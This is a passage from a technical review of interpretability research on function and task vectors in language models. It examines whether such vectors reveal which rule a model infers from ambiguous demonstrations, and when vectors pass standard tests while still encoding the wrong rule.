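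A negative result could mean that the vector is a poor guide to the rule, or that the model doesn't choose a rule for "cut" because it doesn't need one. A second reading, on "walk" in the middle layers, could help tell these explanations apart. If that reading predicts the answer and the reading on "cut" doesn't, the model probably chooses a rule separately for each query. The vector could then still give an early reading, but only in the sense that it comes from an earlier layer.

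### At an earlier layer

Nadaf compared the layers where function vectors work with the layers where the answer becomes readable. Nadaf read the answers with the logit lens. For the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the lens computes

$$\text{scores}_\ell = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U + b_U$$

Here $\mathrm{LayerNorm}$ is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ and $b_U$ are the weights that normally turn the last hidden state into a score for every token. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

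In models with 32 or 42 layers, the function vectors typically worked best when injected at layers 2–8, while answers became readable only around layers 28–32. The gap was smaller for some tasks. For the past tense in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, injection worked best around layer 14, and the answer first became readable at layer 24.

This doesn't mean that a model has inferred its rule by layer 8. Nadaf's prompts name the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector may only have strengthened what the model could already get from the prompt. An ambiguous prompt can't name the task, because that would settle the rule. The best layer for injecting a vector may also differ from the best layer for reading one. In Llama 3.1 8B, Han and colleagues found that hidden states for different tasks were easiest to tell apart at layers 13 and 15.

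Nadaf also tried a stronger decoder, a small two-layer neural network, on the ten combinations of task and model where injection worked but the lens couldn't read the answer. It recovered the answer in five of them. The clearest case was naming the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. There the lens found the answer for 8% of words, while the network found it for 91% at layer 38 of 42. An identical network trained on shuffled labels scored 35%.

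No decoder could read the answer in the other five combinations. But three of those five involve the usual colour of an object, where the network trained on shuffled labels did so well that the test could hardly have detected anything. The other two, the first letter in the base version of Llama and synonyms in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, are better evidence that the answer is unreadable.

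All these decoders looked for the answer rather than the task, so their results don't show that the rule is unreadable. If the answer takes shape later than the rule, that could help with reading the rule early, because a difference between vectors in the middle layers would be less likely to come from the word the model is about to write.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* looked for the rule itself. In its prompts with one corrupted demonstration, the probes detected both operations from the early-to-middle layers, but the logit lens gave both probabilities close to zero until the late layers, where they rose together. So the rules were apparently readable well before the model could name either of them, although the prompts for the two methods weren't identical.

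But the early reading contained both rules and didn't settle which one the model would use. The researchers also found heads in the later layers that gave much less support to the right operation when one demonstration was corrupted. If heads like these make the final choice, a vector from the middle layers shows the candidate rules but not which one the model will choose. Those prompts contained a conflict, whereas a wholly ambiguous prompt might produce a choice earlier, later or not at all.

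A test on "walk" should report how well the vector predicts the answer at every layer. The vector's useful lead is the number of layers between the first layer where it predicts the answer and the first where the answer itself is readable with the lens. Lens results need careful interpretation when one of the rules is copying, because "walk" might score highly just for being in the query.

### After fewer demonstrations

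A model might also represent a rule after one demonstration but need several more before it uses the rule reliably. The experiments with ABA and ABB patterns come closest to showing this. Gemma-2 2B's accuracy on ABA was 17% after one demonstration, 93% after four and 99% after ten. The heads that carry the rule already had a measurable effect after one demonstration, and mostly the same heads carried it after ten. The effect of one important head grew from 0.9 to 7.4.

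The researcher then took prompts with one demonstration and replaced the outputs of these heads with their outputs from prompts with ten demonstrations. Accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. The model could therefore already apply the rule after one demonstration, but the signal to do so was too weak.

It is less clear whether anyone could use this weak signal for an early reading. The effects are averages over 200 pairs of prompts, so the signal might be too noisy to read from a single prompt. The method also finds heads by their influence on the model's output, so a head with a measurable effect has already changed the answer's probability, even if a wrong answer is still more likely. Accuracy had also begun to rise from the 1% measured with no demonstrations. To show that a vector reveals the rule before the model's behaviour does, researchers would have to compare it with the probabilities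 of the answers, not just with accuracy.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared two ways of reading the task from a model as demonstrations accumulate. They trained linear decoders to identify the task from a hidden state, and they extracted task vectors and injected them into prompts without demonstrations. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and 14 simple tasks, in prompts that label each input "Q:" and each output "A:".

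After one complete demonstration, the decoders could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly all of these labels and the line breaks between them. The task vectors, however, generally worked only if they came from the colon just before the answer. Vectors from other tokens gave almost no correct answers on most tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that models track the task throughout the prompt but form a usable representation of it only just before each answer.

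In 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from the last colon improved with more demonstrations, but the ratio of the vector's accuracy to the model's own accuracy with the same demonstrations stayed fairly stable. The vector therefore improved along with the behaviour, not ahead of it. In the other two tasks, which involve counting colours or fruits in a short list, the vector fell behind. The models got much better at counting with more demonstrations, but even with 32, the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy.

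The decoders are the better candidates for an early reading, but they might identify a task by its vocabulary. For example, a prompt full of countries is probably about capital cities. Decoding stayed accurate for a smaller set of tasks with shared vocabulary, so vocabulary isn't the whole explanation, but those tasks still had different correct outputs. In a wholly ambiguous prompt, both rules give the same outputs for the same inputs, so a decoder could succeed only by detecting which rule the model favors.

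How early a task can be read from the vector also depends on the method. The mixture weights of Yan and colleagues weren't much better than a guess after one demonstration. Those weights depend on a match with the reference vectors, whereas a trained decoder can use any difference between tasks.

In two Llama models and three Gemma models, Han and colleagues found a link between accuracy and how well the hidden states separate tasks. They measured separation by how often a hidden state's nearest neighbours identify its task. Separation generally improved with more demonstrations, though the hidden states for some tasks, such as the logical operation XOR, stayed mixed with those for prompts that had no rule.

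They also retrained parts of Llama 3.1 8B to see whether improving the separation would improve accuracy. The tasks were finding a word of a given type, such as a noun, and applying a logical operation to binary numbers:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Word type: task identified | Word type: accuracy | Binary: task identified | Binary: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 25.5% | 43% | 26.2% |
| First ten layers retrained | 95% | 69.4% | 85% | 90.2% |
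| Last ten layers retrained | 68% | 33.9% | 43% | 66.3% |
| Prompt with a stronger hint | 97% | 34.4% | 90% | 57.2% |

Retraining the first ten layers greatly improved both separation and accuracy. Retraining the last ten couldn't change the separation, because the hidden states come from an earlier layer, but it raised accuracy on the binary tasks from 26% to 66%. The model must therefore have had information about the task that the nearest neighbours didn't reveal. Separation is a useful predictor of accuracy across tasks, but a model can perform well even when separation is poor.

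A correlation across tasks also doesn't let us predict a model's behaviour on a single prompt. Suppose the nearest neighbours identify 90% of noun prompts and 50% of adjective prompts, and the model answers the same percentages correctly. The correlation across these two tasks is perfect, but the model may be no more likely to answer correctly on the adjective prompts that the neighbours identify than on the ones they miss. The missing experiment needs to measure the correlation across prompts that share the same two candidate rules.

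### Is there a cheaper way to find out?

The simplest way to learn which rule a model will follow on "walk" is to give it a copy of the prompt that ends in "walk". In these models, information moves only forwards through the prompt, so the demonstrations produce the same hidden states in both prompts. The check adds only a few tokens of computation, and the probabilities of "walk" and "walked" show how strong the preference is.

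Some prompts already contain the check. In "put → put, spread → spread, jump → jumped", the model predicts the next word at the arrow after "jump", before it has processed "jumped". That prediction is its answer to a diagnostic query after two ambiguous demonstrations.

The mixing coefficient does not help when no diagnostic query is available, because it needs reference vectors from prompts that fit only one rule. A demonstration such as "jump → jump" fits copying and not the past tense, so its input, "jump", is a diagnostic query. Anyone who can make the reference vectors can therefore also run the behavioural check. Sparse features and heads that describe the task in words are more promising here, since they might reveal a rule that nobody had listed.

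Asking the model to state its rule can also reveal a rule that researchers hadn't listed. Beger and colleagues used this method to find unintended rules behind correct grid solutions. But the request changes the prompt, and the model might describe one rule and apply another. Researchers can then test the described rule with diagnostic queries. They can also look at the probabilities of different descriptions. In the arithmetic prompts with one corrupted demonstration, these probabilities revealed a competition between two operations that a single written answer would have hidden.

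In a related test, Ye and colleagues asked models to pick out the most informative demonstration. Larger models did this better on some tasks, but performance got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. The test measures whether a model can identify its evidence, not whether it can state the rule it follows.

Their main subject was input attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each part of a prompt contributed to an answer. A method succeeded if it gave the prompt's one decisive demonstration the highest score. The method that usually worked best was input erasure, which hides one demonstration and measures how the probabilities change. If $y$ is the right answer, $y'$ is the other rule's answer, $X$ is the prompt and $X_{\neg i}$ is the prompt with demonstration $i$ hidden, the score is

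$$S_i = \big(q(y \mid X) - q(y \mid X_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y' \mid X) - q(y' \mid X_{\neg i})\big)$$

where $q$ is the model's probability for an answer. Suppose that hiding "jump → jumped" lowers the probability of "walked" from 0.90 to 0.30 and raises that of "walk" from 0.05 to 0.65. The score is $0.60 - (-0.60) = 1.20$. For the query "cut", $y$ and $y'$ are the same word, so the score is always zero. This form of attribution therefore needs a diagnostic query too.

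In Gemma-2 2B, on prompts with ten demonstrations, erasure ranked the decisive demonstration first in 92% of cases for adding and multiplying, but in only 50–56% for the other four pairs of rules. A random guess would succeed in 10%. The model's default rules explain much of the difference. If the model picks the letter in a fixed position by default, and that rule is correct, hiding the decisive demonstration changes little. Each rule in a pair was correct in half of the prompts, so erasure works mainly in the half where the default is wrong. This explanation fits adjectives and title case less well, because the model's default was weaker there but erasure still ranked the decisive demonstration first only 51% of the time.

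Attribution has a more basic limit when a prompt is wholly ambiguous, meaning that no demonstration decides between the rules. If the model's prior determines the choice, no single part of the prompt is responsible for it. Reading the model's internal activations or using a diagnostic query could still detect the preference.

So a vector adds little to a diagnostic query if the goal is to predict the next answer. It is more useful for studying the run on "cut" itself, because a copy of the prompt that ends in "walk" is a different run, and the query can affect how the model weighs the demonstrations, as it did in the capitalization task. A vector can also help explain a split in the probabilities. If the model gives "walk" 45% and "walked" 55%, the answers alone can't show whether the vector already blends the two rules or contains one while later layers bring in the other.

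Reading the vector could also save work when monitoring many prompts for a known pair of rules. Once the reference vectors exist, each reading adds only a few thousand multiplications to a run the model is already doing. Researchers could then use diagnostic queries mainly on prompts with unusual coefficients or vectors far from the line. They would first have to show that the coefficients predict the answers, and they would need to keep testing some ordinary-looking prompts in case the vector doesn't match the model's behaviour.

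## Can a vector pass the usual tests and stand for a different rule?

Before they trust a function vector, researchers usually check that the model does the task when it sees the demonstrations, that repeated extractions give similar vectors, and that injecting the vector raises accuracy. In a 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, vectors passed all three tests and still made the model follow a different rule.

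### Shifting months by k

The model was given a month and had to name the month $k$ months later. If $k$ is 3, March gives June and November gives February. There were 12 tasks, one for each $k$ from 0, which repeats the month, to 11, which gives the month before.

The researchers checked whether the 12 vectors form a circle, as a model's representations of the months themselves do, and found that they don't. As a control, the researchers also extracted vectors from prompts that used only some of the months. Every prompt had the same number of demonstrations, so prompts with fewer months repeated them more often.

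The vectors from prompts that used only September to December did well on the usual tests:

- With demonstrations, the model was right at least 54% of the time for every $k$. Without them, its average accuracy was 8%.
- Two vectors for the same $k$, from separate sets of 50 prompts, had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. With all 12 months, the figure was 0.98.
- Injecting the vectors into prompts without demonstrations raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%.

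For this set, 95% of the months the model produced after injection were neighbours of the query month, split almost evenly between the month before and the month after, whatever $k$ was. For the query "March", a vector for $k = 5$ should give August, but the model typically gave February or April.

Accuracy could triple anyway because the average covers all 12 tasks. Without demonstrations, the model repeats the query month, which is right only when $k$ is 0, so its average accuracy is 1/12. When $k$ is 1 or 11, the right answer is a neighbour of the query month. If the vectors for 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, average accuracy would be 3/12, or 25%. So the whole increase could come from tasks on which the two rules are hard to tell apart.

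### Counting the outputs that fit each rule

The remedy is to count how many outputs fit each rule, using only queries on which the rules give different answers. If $N$ is the number of such queries, $n_A$ the number of outputs that fit the intended rule and $n_B$ the number that fit its rival, the identity margin is

$$\text{margin} = \frac{n_A - n_B}{N}$$

It is 1 if the vector always produces the intended rule and −1 if it always produces the rival.

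Suppose we inject a vector thought to encode the past tense and test it on ten verbs, six like "cut" and four like "walk". If the model copies all ten, its accuracy on the past tense is 60%, which looks like a partial success. But on the four diagnostic queries, all four outputs fit copying and none fits the past tense, so the margin is −1.

In the month experiment, the researchers left out the shifts by 0, 1 and 11 and averaged the margin over the other nine:

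| Months in the demonstrations | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, for the hardest $k$ | Identity margin after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

A vector that produced months at random would have a margin of about −0.08, because each query has two neighbours but only one right answer. The four negative margins are well below that. The positive margins are far from 1, so even the vectors from all 12 months produced the intended shift only part of the time.

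A margin near 0 can mean that the outputs split evenly between the rules or that almost none fit either, so researchers should report both counts as well as the difference. They also have to specify a rival rule before they can calculate the margin. Here the researchers thought of the neighbour rule only after reading the model's outputs, and then chose the margin as a measure. Reading a sample of outputs takes little effort and can reveal an unexpected rival, but a new experiment then has to confirm it.

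### The model did the task, but the vector didn't

With demonstrations in the prompt, the model itself still shifted months by $k$ instead of using the neighbour rule, and its accuracy didn't drop when the query was a month that never appeared in the demonstrations. It was also more accurate on the hardest shift in the four sets with negative margins than in the two with positive margins, so anyone who used this accuracy to choose the best vectors would have picked the wrong ones.

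The vectors hadn't simply stored the demonstrated pairs either. If they had, they would have helped most when the query was a demonstrated month, but for September to December, every output on those queries was a neighbour. The researchers tried 672 injection settings, varying the layer and strength, and none gave a positive margin, so a poor choice of settings doesn't explain the failure.

So anyone who used these vectors to learn which rule the model had inferred would have got the wrong answer. This may be because the vectors carried only part of the task, such as moving along the calendar, while the value of $k$ reached the answer by another route. The researchers didn't trace that route, but they found that the vectors for different shifts shared most of their content (80–95%), with $k$ adding a small correction.

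Such a large shared part makes stability a weak test, since two vectors can be almost identical and still stand for different values of $k$. The vectors for different shifts differed 9 to 16 times as much as repeated extractions of the same vector. But a reliable difference between two vectors doesn't show that they produce different rules.

The researchers attribute the result to the number of distinct months per prompt. With only three, the demonstrations may not fully specify the task, and the vector may represent a familiar one instead, such as naming the next or previous item. The margins are consistent with this, but all four sets with negative margins also consisted of consecutive months, unlike the other two, which could also explain the result. Testing four nonconsecutive months, such as January, April, July and October, would help separate the two explanations.

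The experiment covers one model, one family of tasks and one way of extracting vectors, so we don't know how common the problem is. The researchers also tried the method of Hendel and colleagues, but those vectors didn't produce the intended shift for middle values of $k$, even with all 12 months.

Repetition could easily affect work on ambiguous prompts, though. English has few verbs like "put", so an experimenter who needs many ambiguous demonstrations might repeat them, while drawing the clear ones from a much larger pool. The resulting vectors could then differ because of the repetition and not because of the rule. To avoid this, researchers can give all their prompts the same number of distinct inputs and report that number.

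### When a change of format looks like a change of rule

A second way to misidentify a vector is to compare it with references from a different kind of prompt. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from different question formats.

A small example shows what this can do to a mixing coefficient. Let the first two entries of a vector stand for copying and the past tense, and the last two for lists and multiple-choice questions. Suppose the copying reference comes from lists and the past-tense reference from multiple-choice questions:

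$$a = (1, 0, 3, 0), \qquad b = (0, 1, 0, 3)$$

We now read a vector from a list after which the model has settled on the past tense, $v = (0, 1, 3, 0)$. Then $v - b = (0, 0, 3, -3)$ and $a - b = (1, -1, 3, -3)$, so

$$\lambda = \frac{(v-b)\cdot(a-b)}{|a-b|^2} = \frac{18}{20} = 0.9$$

The coefficient suggests that the model is copying, although $v$ contains no copying. The distance from the line is only a weak sign of this error, since it is 1.3 and the references are 4.5 apart. If both references come from lists, $b$ becomes $(0, 1, 3, 0)$ and the coefficient is 0, as it should be.

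The numbers in the example aren't extreme. Its vectors for two rules in the same format have a cosine similarity of 0.90, like those in Llama 3.1 70B, and its vectors for the same rule in two formats have a similarity of 0.10.

Vectors from multiple-choice questions and lists still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues changed the questions so that the answer was a word instead of a letter in brackets. Language also matters. For the query "salty", a vector from lists of French antonyms mainly raised the probabilities of "su" and "dou", the beginnings of French words for "sweet". In the larger models, vectors from Spanish lists pushed answers towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French lists did. If one of the candidate rules were "translate into French", an antonym vector from Spanish prompts could appear to contain part of that rule.

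### Vectors that stay the same across formats

Opiełka and colleagues also built a second kind of vector, the concept vector, from attention heads whose outputs depend on the relation more than on the format. They used seven relations in three formats (English lists, lists in another language, and multiple-choice questions), with 50 prompts for each combination. For every attention head, they took these steps:

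1. Record the head's output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs.
3. Mark each pair with 1 if the two prompts show the same relation and 0 if they don't, whatever their formats.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

An attention head scores highly if its outputs for two antonym prompts are similar even when one prompt is a French list and the other is a multiple-choice question. The concept vector of a prompt is the sum of the outputs of the top-scoring heads, typically one to five of them. It differs from a function vector only in which heads are summed.

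To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one relation followed by two of translation from English into French. These are conflicting prompts, and the models tended to continue with the translation. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French word and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then injected antonym vectors from each format:

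| Source of the antonym vector | Largest effect of the function vector | Largest effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English lists | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French lists | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The concept vectors had nearly the same effect whatever their source, which makes them attractive as references, but they had almost no effect in prompts without demonstrations. They can strengthen a rule already in the prompt, but they don't introduce one. A concept vector would therefore fail the usual injection test even though it identifies the relation better than a function vector does.

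It is also unclear whether the model relies on the concept heads when it answers. Opiełka and colleagues transferred the outputs of single heads between prompts in different formats, which should favour heads that work in every format. Function-vector heads still had the largest effects, and no concept head ranked in the top five. Function vectors from a single format remain the better choice for learning which rule will drive the answer. Concept vectors could be a useful second reading when the formats can't match, but researchers would first have to check that these vectors separate rules as similar as copying and the past tense. The concept heads were selected to distinguish seven broad relations, such as synonyms and plurals, so they may miss finer differences.

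Smaller changes of wording seem to do less harm. Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", then extracted a vector with one template and injected it with another. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the past tense fell from 89% to 79%, and accuracy on antonyms didn't fall at all. The largest drop was for English-to-Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%. Vectors transferred about as well between different styles of template as within the same style.

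These results don't establish which rule the vectors encoded, because Nadaf's templates all name the task. A stricter test would be to inject the antonym vector into a neutral prompt, such as "salty →", and count antonym and synonym outputs separately.

Nadaf's comparison shows that the angle between two vectors is a poor substitute for such a test. After accounting for the task, cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in how well the vectors transferred. Every model had pairs with a similarity above 0.80 but a transfer accuracy below 40%. Two vectors may therefore have similar effects even if they are nearly perpendicular, and a small angle between them doesn't guarantee similar effects.

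### Can an instruction supply a reference vector?

The instruction "Repeat the word" specifies copying without demonstrations, so it could be a convenient source for a reference vector. It would also avoid some of the traces that particular demonstrations leave. But its format is very different, and the model may process instructions differently from demonstrations.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* tests this on about 50 tasks. The researchers had a much larger model write instructions for each task, kept the five that worked best, and applied Todd and colleagues' procedure. Since an instruction has no labels to shuffle, they replaced it with uninformative text of a similar length: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for another task.

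The models behaved much the same with either kind of prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 85% accuracy both with instructions and with ten demonstrations. But only four of its 20 most important heads for instructions were also among the 20 most important for demonstrations. The overlap was also four in the base version, and seven in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or demonstrations from under 20% to over 50%. They worked better in models trained further to follow instructions than in base models. Even in those models, the task seemed to be spread over more heads with instructions than with demonstrations. In the four main models, the ten strongest demonstration heads had an average effect 2.7 to 6.5 times that of the ten strongest instruction heads.

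Injecting both kinds of vector together usually gave higher accuracy than injecting either alone. Part of this gain came from a stronger injection, since injecting the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so the gain is not clear evidence that the two kinds contain different information.

A reference vector has to come from the same heads as the vector it is compared with, so a reference made from an instruction has to use the outputs of the demonstration heads on a prompt that contains the instruction. The study tested this combination and the reverse, in which instruction heads supply the outputs and the prompt contains demonstrations. Both gave lower accuracy than matched heads and prompts, and the combination that a reference needs usually lowered it more.

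Instructions could still supply the references. If both references come from instructions, whatever the two instructions have in common cancels in $a - b$. In the earlier example, references of $(1, 0, 0, 3)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 3)$ would still give a coefficient of 0 for $v = (0, 1, 3, 0)$, even though $v$ comes from a list. This works only if copying and the past tense differ in the same direction in both formats. Near-perpendicular vectors don't settle whether they do, because a large difference in format can hide a small shared part. Researchers could test this by applying the instruction references to demonstrations that fit only one rule. The references are unsuitable unless copying demonstrations give coefficients near 1 and past-tense demonstrations give coefficients near 0.

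Another option would be to put the instruction before the ambiguous demonstrations. "Repeat each word" and "Give the past tense" could each precede the same list of "put → put" and "spread → spread". The demonstrations for the two reference vectors would then have the same format, words and outputs, which isn't possible with demonstrations that fit only one rule. But the instruction might affect the answer through other attention heads and leave the function vector unchanged. An experimenter would have to check that the two reference vectors differ, and that injecting each one makes the model follow the corresponding rule.

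### Testing the wrong rule on purpose

An identity margin compares the intended rule with a rival in the outputs. A complementary test swaps in a vector for the wrong rule to check that the intended vector has an effect the wrong one doesn't. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three operations on ordered lists of 16 items: moving to the next item, moving to the previous one, and reflecting the list end to end. The prompts described the operations in words.

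Shan took the difference between the model's hidden states when it had to give the previous and the next item, then added it to a run on a different list. For example, the difference for the number 3 went into a run in which the model had to give the letter after "i". If the difference carries the change of operation, the probability should move from "j" to "h". The measure is

$$\log P(\text{"h"}) - \log P(\text{"j"})$$

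This serves the same purpose as an identity margin, but it uses probabilities, so it can detect a shift even when the most likely answer stays the same.

For comparison, Shan also added 32 random vectors of the same length and the difference for a wrong operation. Of 36 combinations of lists, operations and wordings, five passed on the first set of data and three on the second, but only one on both. In that one, changing "next" to "previous" transferred between numbers and letters, with a p-value of 0.007 after correction for the number of combinations. The result shows that a vector can distinguish the two neighbours that the month vectors mixed up, but it comes from one model and one wording.

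Yan and colleagues ran a similar control on their small models by assigning the reference vectors to the wrong tasks. This is a stricter test than injecting random vectors, because the wrong references are as typical of the model's hidden states as the right ones.

The month experiment shows how much that choice can matter. It used two kinds of threshold for chance results, one from random data and one from the real vectors after shuffling which vector belonged to which $k$. The threshold from random data was about 150 times lower than the one from shuffled vectors for two measurements, and 100 times higher for another.

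In their work on partly ambiguous prompts, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of format by giving all their prompts the same layout. They varied where the decisive demonstrations appeared. But they scored each vector by its accuracy on the intended task. If a vector scores low on the past-tense task, for instance, we can't tell from the score whether it produced copies or something unrelated. Counting the copies among the wrong answers from those injections would give the identity margin without any further runs of the model.

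## Which rules leave no single vector to read?

The vectors in the month experiment carried the wrong rule. On other tasks, a model follows the right rule when it sees demonstrations, but no single vector carries enough of the rule to replace the demonstrations. If only one of two candidate rules has a usable vector, comparing a reading with a reference vector for each rule isn't a fair test of which one the model inferred.

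### A task vector as one demonstration

Dong et al. (2026), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a task vector acts like a single demonstration distilled from those in the prompt. If so, a single task vector could not convey a rule that takes several demonstrations to specify.

Their argument uses linear transformers, simplified networks whose attention leaves out the exponential step that normally turns matches into weights. The inputs and outputs in each prompt are vectors related by a hidden matrix, $y_i = W x_i$, which the network has to infer. Up to scaling, one layer of such a network uses the estimate

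$$\hat{W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

For a query $q$, each demonstration adds $y_i\,(x_i \cdot q)$ to the answer. This is the demonstration's output $y_i$ scaled by how closely its input $x_i$ matches the query.

When the prompt has an arrow between each input and output, the network can also store a weighted sum of the demonstrations at the final arrow, with input part $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and output part $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. Dong et al. show that training can settle into this pattern, though not that it must. If we inject the sum into a prompt that contains only a query, it is the only demonstration the network has:

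$$\hat{W}' = \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^\top, \qquad \hat{W}' q = \bar{y}\,(\bar{x} \cdot q)$$

The answer to any query is a multiple of $\bar{y}$. A matrix whose outputs all lie on one line has rank one. A rule whose outputs point in several independent directions has a higher rank, and no single demonstration can specify it.

In trained linear transformers, injecting the vector worked about as well as giving one demonstration. A real language model also showed signs of the same process. Its final arrow drew on all the demonstrated outputs just before the layer where injection worked best.

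In this theory, the vector is only a backup. The linear transformers did equally well on prompts with and without arrows. The stored sum became useful only when training randomly deleted tokens, because it could then stand in for lost demonstrations. A rule could be readable from such a backup even if the vector didn't affect the answer. Large models seem to rely more on their vectors, since Hendel and colleagues could usually change the task by overwriting the state at the arrow.

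### Rules that run in both directions

Swapping the case of letters is a small example of a rule with a higher rank. Let "a" be the vector $(1, 0)$ and "A" the vector $(0, 1)$. The matrix that turns each into the other is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The demonstration "a → A" alone gives a matrix that turns "a" into "A" but turns "A" into zero. Averaging "a → A" with "A → a" makes both $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ equal to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The answer to either query is then $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, equal parts "a" and "A", so the vector identifies the letter but not its case.

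Dong et al. prove that a rank-one matrix can turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line through the origin, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix to both sides gives $x = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

To test this on a real model, they combined ordinary tasks with their reverses. A prompt might read "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", with "d" as the right answer. These are the accuracies for LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations:

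| Task | One direction: demonstrations | One direction: vector | Both directions: demonstrations | Both directions: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Past tense | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| Plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

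Swapping case gives the clearest result. The model does it perfectly with demonstrations, but with the vector instead, it usually gives the right letter in a random case. The two-way past tense is weaker evidence, because the model scores only 52% even with demonstrations.

Copying and antonyms are the exceptions, which Dong et al. explain as the cases $y = x$ and $y = -x$. A simpler explanation is that "repeat the word" and "give the opposite" are each one familiar instruction that works in either direction. Rank can't fully explain the results, because a rank-one matrix also couldn't turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals, yet the vector for upper case works. The model must already know the pairs from training, so the vector only has to select that knowledge. On this reading, the experiment shows that one vector has trouble selecting two procedures and specifying when to use each.

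A vector can also improve results more than one ordinary demonstration does. In LLaMA 13B, vectors made from ten demonstrations reached 85% on grammatical tasks such as plurals, while the model needed three or four ordinary demonstrations to do as well. On two-way tasks, the vectors reached 51%, between the results for one demonstration (45%) and two (56%). Dong et al. also injected a different vector at every arrow of a prompt with a few demonstrations, but this beat injecting one vector by only 1 to 2 points on two-way tasks.

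A follow-up, *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (2026), replaces the fixed vector with a function of the input. The information this function takes from the demonstrations is necessary for the model to select and carry out a family of tasks that the function was trained on, but it isn't enough to construct an unseen family.

A rule that works in both directions can mislead researchers even when the model has clearly inferred it. Suppose the prompt is "jump → jumped, walked → walk, play → played, talked → talk". One rule, switching the tense, fits every pair. But if the task vector is roughly a weighted sum of the demonstrations, it should lie about halfway between a reference vector for changing present to past and one for changing past to present. A researcher with only those two references would report a mixing coefficient of about 0.5 and might conclude that the model had not settled on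 one rule.

### Rules that only several demonstrations define

A model can often recognize a rule it already knows from one demonstration. But each demonstration of a rule for sorting things into categories gives only one point on one side of a boundary. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (later renamed *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*), Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of rule in LLaMA 7B.

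Their knowledge task was naming capital cities, and one demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 70%. In their main categorization task, the model received a string of one to ten random letters and had to answer 0 if it had fewer than six letters and 1 otherwise. "wkc → 0" is consistent with a boundary anywhere above three letters, so the boundary becomes clear only when the prompt includes strings of five and six letters. The model needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80% on this task.

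The researchers then injected the hidden state from the final arrow into a prompt without demonstrations. For capital cities, vectors from three or more demonstrations did as well as the demonstrations themselves. For string length, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Next, they gave the model a prompt with different strings and random answers, and replaced the hidden states at the answer positions with those from a proper prompt. Doing this in the middle layers restored most or all of the lost accuracy, and it worked better when they replaced the states at more answer positions. The original strings were no longer in the prompt, so the hidden states from the proper prompt must carry information about them.

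Here are the results for several categorization tasks, where guessing gives 50%:

| Rule for answering 1 | Demonstrations | Vector from one prompt | Averaged vector | Answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more letters, only "a" and "b" | 78% | 57% | 61% | 66% |
| Six or more letters, any letters | 72% | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| Digit is 5 or more | 64% | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| Second number at least as large as the first, 8 demonstrations | 57% | 50% | 51% | 53% |
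| The same, 16 demonstrations | 71% | 55% | 56% | 61% |

Zheng and colleagues report that the answer positions beat the task vector on every task, but the averaged vector did slightly better on digits. A single vector also helped on the other tasks. On the first of these, demonstrations add 28 points over guessing. The vector from one prompt recovered 7 of those points, the averaged vector 11, and the answer positions 16. So a single position holds a little of the rule, and the answer positions together hold more.

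The model may never work out the boundary. It could instead compare the new string with each demonstrated one and copy the answers of the most similar. The query would then have to draw on many positions at once, and no vector from a prompt with a dummy query could contain the result. Removing the information about string length from the answer positions at layer 13 hardly lowered accuracy, which is evidence against this explanation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that those positions hold something more abstract than the string's length. But their method removes only one part of the hidden state, so traces of the length could have remained.

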